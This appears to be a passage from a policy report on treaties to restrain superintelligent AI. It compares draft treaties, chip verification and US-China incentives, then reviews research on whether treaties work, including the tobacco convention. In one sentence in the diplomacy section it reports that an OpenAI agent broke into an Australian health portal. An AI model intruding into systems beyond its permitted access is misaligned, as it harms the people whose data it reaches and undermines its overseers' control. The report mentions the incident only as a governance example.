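| Council of Europe convention | Safeguards, supervision and remedies for AI in the public sector; a law or another measure for other companies |
| Conditional treaty | Power for officials to examine models and stop training; compulsory audits; a duty on cloud companies to identify customers and report their use of computing power |
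| MIRI's website draft | A ban on large training runs; registration and inspection of chips; controls on chip sales; penalties for banned research; protection for whistleblowers |
| CIGI's framework convention | Hardly any at first; under the safety protocol, licensing and a ban on the riskiest projects |

The laws now in force in the EU and California would not satisfy the conditional treaty, because they do not let an official stop a training run.

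### Whether inspectors could find the chips

AI chips are easier to trace than most dangerous goods. According to the notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could follow new chips from a few factories, whereas chemical inspectors have to cover plants all over the world.

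Finding the chips that companies already own is harder. MIRI's researchers estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to do 10^22 calculations and two years to do 10^24. The table extends their arithmetic to larger clusters and adds their view of how easily other countries could find each cluster.

| H100 chips | Time for 10^24 calculations | Time for 10^26 calculations | Chance of discovery |
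| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Low |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Probably high |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | High |

A state that hid 1,000 chips could therefore break the draft's limit in less than two weeks and might never be caught. But its model would be smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and those chips would need more than three years for a training run of 10^26 calculations, the scale at which California's law starts to apply. Verification is fairly strong against the largest projects but weak near the limit, which MIRI set low partly to leave a safety margin.

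Better algorithms would reduce that margin, so the plan relies heavily on the ban on research, which is the hardest part to verify. A few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method in secret. Under the draft, inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors could watch many of the best-known experts. Monitoring the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would be much harder.

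Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so connecting chips with slow cables could prevent large training runs while still allowing people to use existing models. Slow cables would not stop those models from doing AI research. MIRI's researchers wrote in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for such research to matter much. That assumption is weaker now that companies use their models to help develop the next ones.

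Chips that report their own use would make inspections less intrusive, but the draft's notes cite an estimate that reliable ones would take two to five years to develop. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible of the available methods and devices built into chips the least. The conditional treaty could start with customs and financial records and add other methods later. A treaty that bans superintelligence would need stronger assurance of compliance from the start, because one successful violation could defeat its purpose.

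### Whether the United States and China would join

In an R Street Institute paper, Adam Thierer doubts that any major power will hold back while its rivals advance, and argues that a global AI regulator would be unwise and pauses futile. He would rely on soft law and on communication between governments, companies and professional bodies. Other researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review do not reject a treaty in principle, but think economic and political rivalry makes one infeasible for now. They would strengthen existing bodies and non-binding agreements, which might prepare the way for a treaty.

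Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to accept their plan, but argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so leaders who understood the danger would want to stop it everywhere. They estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up.

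An example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose two states can each race or stop. A state that races alone gains a lead worth 20. If both race, each has an even chance of that lead, worth 10 on average. The risk of a catastrophe, in which each state would lose 200, is the same whether one or both race. If both stop, each gets 0.

| Risk of catastrophe | Result for each if both race | Result for a state that races alone | What follows |
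| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 6 | 16 | Neither state wants a treaty |
| 7% | −4 | 6 | Both gain from a treaty, but each gains more by cheating |
| 15% | −20 | −10 | Each wants to stop if it can trust the other to stop |

If a government puts the risk at 15%, reliable inspections may be enough to persuade it to accept a treaty. At 7%, the treaty also needs penalties, and at 2%, neither inspections nor penalties will persuade it. These percentages are invented, but Thierer's prediction fits governments that consider the risk small, while MIRI's plan assumes that governments will come to see it as large.

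Researchers also disagree about the risk. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Clearer evidence of danger would probably do more than better drafting to bring the two governments into a treaty.

### Whether a treaty could keep up

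Talks on the Council of Europe convention began in 2022, and the convention was still not in force at the start of 2026. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a limit on computation set at the beginning of those four years would have been about 80 times too high by the end.

Treaty designers try to solve this by letting experts change the numerical limits. Under the conditional treaty, the safety institutes would revise the threshold. In MIRI's website draft, the head of the agency could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the council approved it. This is far quicker than the process under the Montreal Protocol, where tighter schedules bind parties after six months. Changing the purpose of one of the draft's articles would still need every party's agreement.

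Letting treaty officials change limits quickly creates a political problem. A parliament might approve a limit of 10^24 calculations, and officials abroad might later lower it to 10^23, making some of its companies' projects illegal. The American court that refused to enforce the ozone treaty parties' decisions on methyl bromide might also refuse to enforce such a change. Congress could avoid some of this trouble by authorizing the regulator in advance to follow treaty changes within a set range, much as it let the Environmental Protection Agency bring forward the end date for CFCs.

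Revising the threshold faster does not help if computation stops being a good measure of danger. Developers already improve models' performance by letting them compute for longer when they answer, which adds nothing to the training total. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes add other measures to the threshold. Their treaty could also adapt more easily because a pause depends on tests of the model itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan could fail if progress no longer required so many chips.

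### Power and lost benefits

A treaty strong enough to stop superintelligence would give its enforcers great power. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They also say their plan would forgo useful AI, cause losses for industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and give up the American lead.

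The treaty's proponents argue that the present course is more dangerous than a treaty. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. The proponents suggest multinational control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If it is decades away, or never comes, people would live with the treaty's surveillance and lose the benefits of more advanced AI in exchange for very little protection.

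A halt on AI development could delay large benefits. More capable models might speed up medical research, and patients who died during a halt lasting decades would miss any treatments that came after it. MIRI's exceptions for medicine would preserve some of this research, but its plan aims to stop general models from improving, and nobody knows which discoveries those models would have led to. The conditional treaty would sacrifice fewer of these benefits because it stops only the projects that the institutes judge too risky. It is also riskier, since the institutes might miss a warning sign.

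CIGI's joint laboratory would let some of the riskier work continue without a race between companies. But it would put the most capable systems in one institution, and the states that controlled it would have an advantage over everyone else. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list a possible protocol against concentrations of power. Countries that were not among the first members would have good reason to demand this protocol before the laboratory opened.

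### Diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

Governments have so far created forums to discuss AI but have not agreed on limits. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's reports cover only non-military AI and do not prescribe policy. They could still bring governments' estimates of the risk closer together.

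The United States told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected central control of AI by international bodies, and it opposed the panel's appointment in February 2026. China has been keener on new institutions, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. But supporting an institution is a much smaller commitment for China than letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

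The two countries took a first step together after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026. Axios reported that they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The incident channel could help soon if each side used it promptly. After OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian health portal, the warning took 83 days to arrive, and a similar delay between Washington and Beijing could lead one side to mistake an accident for an attack.

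The dialogue is compatible with the staged plan proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, but it is equally compatible with Thierer's preference for communication without a treaty. Trump said in the same month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, ANI reported. The Associated Press reported that both men briefed the UN Security Council later that month. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

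These promises are voluntary, and a company that slows down may lose customers to one that does not. American antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, so companies that coordinated on their own could face lawsuits. A national law requiring the same pause of every developer would largely remove that risk, and a treaty could extend the rule to their foreign competitors.

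## What the cases share and what studies of treaties find

Governments have used seven international instruments, from Resolution 1540 to the Council of Europe's AI convention, to deal with the kinds of dangers a general treaty would cover. The first table shows what each instrument requires and how long it took to take effect after the first formal proposal or negotiating mandate.

| Instrument | Time to take effect | Duty to legislate | Verification | Enforcement |
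| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution 1540 | 7 months | Explicit | Reports, checked by experts | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 17 years | Explicit, with criminal penalties | Declarations and inspections | Trade limits for outsiders; loss of voting rights |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 7 years | "Any necessary measures" | None | Complaint to the Security Council |
| Montreal Protocol | 4 years | Trade licensing, added in 1997 | Reported data; air measurements | Trade bans for outsiders |
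| Paris Agreement | 5 years | Measures of each state's choice | Reports with expert review | None |
| Pandemic Agreement | Over 5 years so far | Hardly any | Self-reports | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Talks began in 2022; not in force in January 2026 | Legislation or other measures | Reports | None |

The second table shows who took part and what changed.

| Instrument | States that matter most | National law | The harm itself |
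| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution 1540 | All bound | More prohibitions, with many gaps | Unknown |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Nearly all joined | 130 of 193 parties have the basic laws | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria kept using the weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly all joined; the Soviet Union cheated | Fewer laws than for chemical weapons | Few known programmes, for uncertain reasons |
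| Montreal Protocol | All joined | Quotas and licences for companies | Ozone layer recovering |
| Paris Agreement | China in, United States out | Many pledges, fewer laws | Lower forecasts of warming; emissions still too high |
| Pandemic Agreement | United States left the talks | None yet | None yet |
| Council of Europe AI convention | United States signed; China absent | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

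The wording of the duty to legislate matters less than one might expect. Resolution 1540 states the duty very clearly but left many gaps in national laws. The Montreal Protocol's yearly limits led governments to control companies years before the protocol required trade licensing. A limit that outsiders can check may put more pressure on a parliament than an instruction to pass laws.

Only the ozone treaty was followed by a clear, measured improvement in the problem it was meant to solve. It included trade bans and money for poorer countries, and cheap substitutes were available, but one success is not enough to tell which of these was essential. The three most recent agreements include none of the ozone treaty's penalties.

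Seven cases, chosen because they are relevant to catastrophic risk, are too few to show whether treaties work in general.

### The largest review of treaty effects

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to answer that question by pooling the existing research in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries, but only 82 reported their results in enough detail to be pooled. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

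The team published its plan in advance, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. The plan listed comparisons by policy field, enforcement and number of member states, which made it harder to pick out only the comparisons that gave striking results.

The studies measured different outcomes, such as trade flows and child labour. To compare them, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). For example, an estimated 2% cut in emissions with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points has a Z-statistic of 4, while a 10% cut with a standard error of 5 points has a Z-statistic of only 2. The Z-statistic therefore shows how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large or valuable it is.

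Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects, but that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Two of the strongest intended effects were less child labour and easier migration to new member countries, both linked to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

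The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. This explanation is plausible, but every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare with its members.

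The review also compared four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it. Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that enforcement means a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific consequence.

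*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* (Hoffman, Caleo and colleagues, 2015) helps explain the difference. In a trade agreement, each state opens its market in exchange for access to other states' markets, so it benefits directly when they comply. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange. Disarmament treaties rely on inspections because every state has an interest in whether each of the others complies.

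The poor result for oversight and transparency is weak evidence against using weapons inspectors. A committee that reads government reports does much less than an inspector who takes samples at a factory. Inspections also help most when a state is willing to disarm but afraid that its rivals will cheat, which is rarely the problem in human rights.

Smaller negotiations seemed to produce better treaties, especially those with fewer than about five countries. Treaties from economic organisations had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. One likely reason is that negotiators at large conferences weaken a text until everyone can accept it, as happened with the Pandemic Agreement. Small groups may also do better because their members already agree.

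Treaties' effects were largest when researchers measured them from signing, much smaller when they measured from ratification, and zero when they measured from entry into force. The researchers infer that negotiations change governments' attitudes more than legal duties do. This is the most awkward finding for anyone who wants treaties to change national law. But some governments change their law before they ratify. The United Kingdom normally passes the necessary legislation first, so a study that compared British law just before and just after ratification would find no effect even if the treaty were the only reason for the new statute.

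### Limits of the evidence

The title of the 2022 review is stronger than its evidence. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", and a treaty that has been insufficiently studied may still have worked. Environmental treaties could also have no clear effect as a group even if the Montreal Protocol worked very well, because an average for a whole field can hide a success.

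A more basic difficulty is that states choose which treaties to join. Suppose 60 of 100 states ratify a treaty, and 48 of them would have passed the required law anyway. Of the 40 that do not ratify, 12 pass the same law. The law then exists in 80% of members and 30% of non-members, although the treaty changed nothing. This bias makes treaties look more effective than they are, so when studies still find poor results, the true effects may be even worse. But selection can also make treaties look less effective, because a government may join when its problem is getting worse or when it wants to deflect criticism.

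The finding on enforcement has the same problem, because governments accept penalties most readily when they already expect to comply. Hoffman and colleagues observed in 2015 that states often adopt a binding treaty but remove its ambitious content, which they save for non-binding declarations. Adding sanctions to a treaty that governments dislike, as Kohler's plan would, might therefore produce weaker duties or fewer members instead of better compliance.

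Treaties can also change what happens in countries that never join. If a manufacturer in a non-member country stops using a banned chemical because its main customers are in member states, conditions improve in the non-member country too, and comparing members with non-members understates the treaty's effect. If a company moves its dangerous work from a member to a non-member, the comparison overstates the effect.

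With catastrophic risks, success means that the catastrophe does not happen. Suppose a treaty cuts the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of fifty years without nuclear war then rises from about 61% to about 78%. Fifty such years are only about 1.3 times as likely with the treaty as without it, so they would be very weak evidence that it worked, even though halving the risk would be an enormous achievement.

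Researchers therefore have to study things that happen more often, such as new laws or destroyed weapons. These are useful to study only if they reduce the danger. Tobacco is a good subject for testing whether they do, because researchers can count both the laws and the smokers.

### What the tobacco convention did to national laws

Two academics, Ruth Roemer and Allyn Taylor, proposed a treaty on tobacco in 1993. WHO members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, and it took effect in 2005. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* (McHardy, 2021) describes those twelve years as record time. The convention had 182 parties by 2021.

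The convention calls for measures such as smoke-free public places, health warnings and limits on advertising. It has no penalties, and its parties supervise themselves through regular meetings and reports. Durojaye (2017), in *The WHO Tobacco Convention*, objects that this leaves governments to judge their own compliance. Reporting was also uneven. South Africa and Chad both ratified the convention in 2006, but South Africa had since sent five reports and Chad two.

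Several studies suggest that the convention still sped up legislation. Uang, Hiilamo and Glantz (2016) found that countries adopted smoke-free laws faster after ratifying it. *Prevalence and correlates of different smoking bans in homes and cars* reports the same association for other measures against smoking. Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade*, reviewed 17 of the convention's articles and 128 studies, and found smoke-free laws were among the provisions countries had carried out most fully.

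*Smokefree Policies in Latin America and the Caribbean* credits the convention with changing the region's political climate, but also lists other causes: professional campaigners, foreign funding, technical support and cooperation between governments and civil society. A regional initiative for smoke-free laws had begun in 2001, before the convention existed. *Stakeholder's Assessment of the Awareness and Effectiveness of Smoke-free Law in Thailand* notes that Thailand had passed its main smoke-free law in 1992.

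Some of the new laws were also weak. In January 2006 Spain banned smoking in workplaces but let the owners of bars and restaurants smaller than 100 square metres decide whether to allow it. *The so-called "Spanish model"* shows that this exception resembled programmes promoted by the tobacco company Philip Morris, and that other countries in Europe and Latin America then passed similar, ineffective laws.

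Guidelines under the convention call for complete smoke-free policies within five years, although the convention itself sets no deadline. China ratified the convention in 2005. Fourteen years later, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Subnational smoke-free laws in China*, examined 125 Chinese cities and found smoke-free laws in only 21. The laws in nine of those cities covered all indoor workplaces and public places.

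The convention has also helped governments defend their laws in court. Philip Morris brought an investment claim against Uruguay over its rules on cigarette packaging and lost in 2016. McHardy considers the convention crucial to Uruguay's defence. A treaty can therefore help a legislature that already wants to act but fears being sued. This might also matter for countries that regulate powerful technology companies.

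### Whether smoking fell faster

Two research teams have tested whether the convention reduced smoking itself, and they disagree. Both used interrupted time series analysis, which extends the earlier trend into later years and compares it with what happened.

Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, studied cigarettes smoked per adult in 71 countries that account for over 95% of world consumption. World consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, and it did not fall faster after the convention. They also built a model to forecast consumption from each country's economy, politics and tobacco industry. In 2008 the average adult smoked 150 more cigarettes than the model forecast, but only a difference of at least 364, in either direction, would have been statistically significant. The comparison could therefore have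 missed a moderate benefit.

Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, studied people aged 10 to 24, who are more likely to start smoking, and people aged 45 to 59 who had quit. Ten years after ratification, the share of young people who smoked was 7.5% lower than expected from the earlier trend. They estimate 24 million fewer young smokers, although the plausible range is 0.4 million to 47.6 million.

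| | Hoffman and colleagues (2019) | Paraje and colleagues (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries | 71 | 170, without China |
| Earlier trend | From 1970 | 10 years before ratification |
| Data | Compiled national figures | Modelled estimates based on surveys |
| World result | No faster fall | Faster fall among the young |
| High-income countries | Consumption fell below the forecast | Fall among the young slowed |
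| Poorer countries | Consumption rose above the forecast | Fall among the young sped up |

Paraje and colleagues criticise the 2019 study for using 2003 as its starting date, when only five countries ratified, and for relying on trends that go back to 1970. Their criticism of the old trends is fair, but the one about the starting date is weaker, because the study also lined up its data by the year the convention bound each country and still found no faster fall.

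The later study has its own weakness, which is that a statistical model fills in missing years in its data and can smooth away the sudden changes the method looks for. The team acknowledges this, and found similar results in 65 countries with better surveys. It also separately analysed China, where about a third of the world's smokers live. The share of young people there who smoked rose from 10.7% at ratification to 13.1% ten years later.

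The two teams may disagree partly because they measured smoking differently. In a country where incomes are rising, fewer teenagers might start smoking while adults who already smoke buy more cigarettes. But the opposite results for rich and poor countries are hard to reconcile fully. Nearly every country joined the convention, so neither team had a good comparison group, and the convention's effect on smoking remains uncertain.

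National laws can spread without the harm falling any faster, for several reasons. The laws may have large exceptions, like Spain's, or officials may not enforce them. Smoking was already falling in many countries, so some laws may only have continued a trend. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries, and that tobacco companies moved their marketing there as rich countries tightened their rules. If so, the laws may have reduced smoking where they were strict but shifted some of it to other countries.

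The convention is also weakest on the most effective measure, tobacco taxes, which it encourages but leaves each government free to set. In the 23 countries where the tax share of the price rose by at least 10 percentage points, Paraje and colleagues found youth smoking 21.8% below the earlier trend after ten years, compared with 7.1% in the 137 countries with smaller increases or none. The 23 governments may also have been more committed to tobacco control in other ways, but the gap is large. Counting laws would have missed it, because a country with a smoke-free law and a low tax would score about the same as one with a high tax.

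### Agreements among a few states

Talks on a worldwide plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025 after 12 days without progress on the text. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* summarises Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater's argument that environmental treaties now produce many meetings and decisions but very little real-world impact. One response is to start a treaty with fewer countries.

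The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had only two original parties, the United States and the Soviet Union. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while inspectors from the other side watched. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. It had lasted about thirty years, which is respectable for an agreement between rivals, but its end shows how much a two-party treaty depends on each party.

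A small agreement can also grow. The Montreal Protocol began with 46 countries, including the major producers, and became universal in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

Barrett (2024) recommends binding agreements on narrow but crucial sectors, enforced through trade. Besides the ozone treaty, he cites MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. An older treaty had limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where almost nobody could see it, and many crews ignored the limits. MARPOL required tankers to have equipment that reduced the need to discharge oil. Port officials could check for the equipment and detain ships without it, and the political scientist Ronald Mitchell found that nearly all the tankers required to install it did.

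This lesson is useful for other hazards because, for example, an inspector can check whether a DNA synthesizer has screening software much more easily than whether its owner has ever made something dangerous. It also matters that a tanker has to enter port somewhere, while a dangerous laboratory may never need anything from the countries that want to regulate it.

Agreements among a few states suit dangers that only a few states can create, such as very large nuclear arsenals or, for now, the most capable AI models. They are poorly suited to engineered pathogens, because safety from those depends on every country.

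### Rules that spread from one market to another

A large market can sometimes change foreign law without a treaty. Countries that wanted to join the European Union had to adopt strict tobacco rules, and Hoffman and colleagues offer this as one reason smoking fell faster in Europe after 2003. However, few governments can offer a reward as large as EU membership.

Access to customers is a more common incentive. After the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, some international companies extended parts of it to customers everywhere, and Brazil passed a similar law in 2018. A company tends to use one standard worldwide when running two versions of its product would cost more, but if two versions are cheap, it can follow the strict rule only in Europe.

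Like American rules on synthetic DNA, an import ban puts pressure only on those who sell to the country that imposes it. In 2015, Hoffman and colleagues noted that only 34 countries could export meat to the United States, so an American ban on meat from farms that misuse antibiotics would have had no direct effect on most of the world. Such a ban could also violate World Trade Organization rules if it was meant to change farming abroad rather than protect American consumers.

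Market rules also do little about work that never leaves a laboratory, such as a developer's internal use of an AI model.

Model laws take even less effort, because any parliament can copy one. The UN's 1985 model law on commercial arbitration, the private settlement of business disputes, is the basis of legislation in more than 90 states. A country that adopts it becomes more attractive to foreign companies, so it benefits even if its neighbours do nothing. A parliament has no such reason to copy a safety rule that mostly benefits other countries. Model laws therefore help governments that are willing to act but short of lawyers. The spread of Spain's smoking exception also shows that parliaments can copy a bad law as easily as a good one, particularly when an industry promotes it.

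McHardy points out that countries can legislate for most of what treaties require without a treaty. This is true for tobacco, where a country gets most of the health benefit of its own law, but much less true for catastrophic risks.

### Soft law that later hardens

Some binding treaties grew out of guidelines. In 1970 the World Health Assembly called on governments to reduce smoking, and in 1979 a WHO expert committee set out a range of policies (Puska and Daube, 2018, *Impact assessment of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*). The convention followed 33 years after the first call, which is far too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

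Rules on reporting nuclear accidents became binding much faster. The International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines in 1985 on reporting accidents that could spread radiation across borders. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments used them to draft a binding convention on early notification. They adopted it in September, five months after the accident, and it took effect in October. The guidelines had not made the Soviet Union report Chernobyl promptly, but they gave negotiators a text to start from when governments were suddenly ready to act. Guidelines on reporting AI incidents could serve the same purpose, though this would depend on a disaster small enough that people can still learn from it.

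Some soft law works without ever becoming a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force's recommendations are not binding, but Hoffman and colleagues describe its lists of countries with lax controls on money laundering as having considerable coercive power.

Without that kind of pressure, governments often ignore guidelines. The World Organisation for Animal Health asks its members to monitor the use of antibiotics in animals. In a 2012 survey, only 27% of the 152 countries that replied had a system for doing so, and in Africa the figure was 5%.
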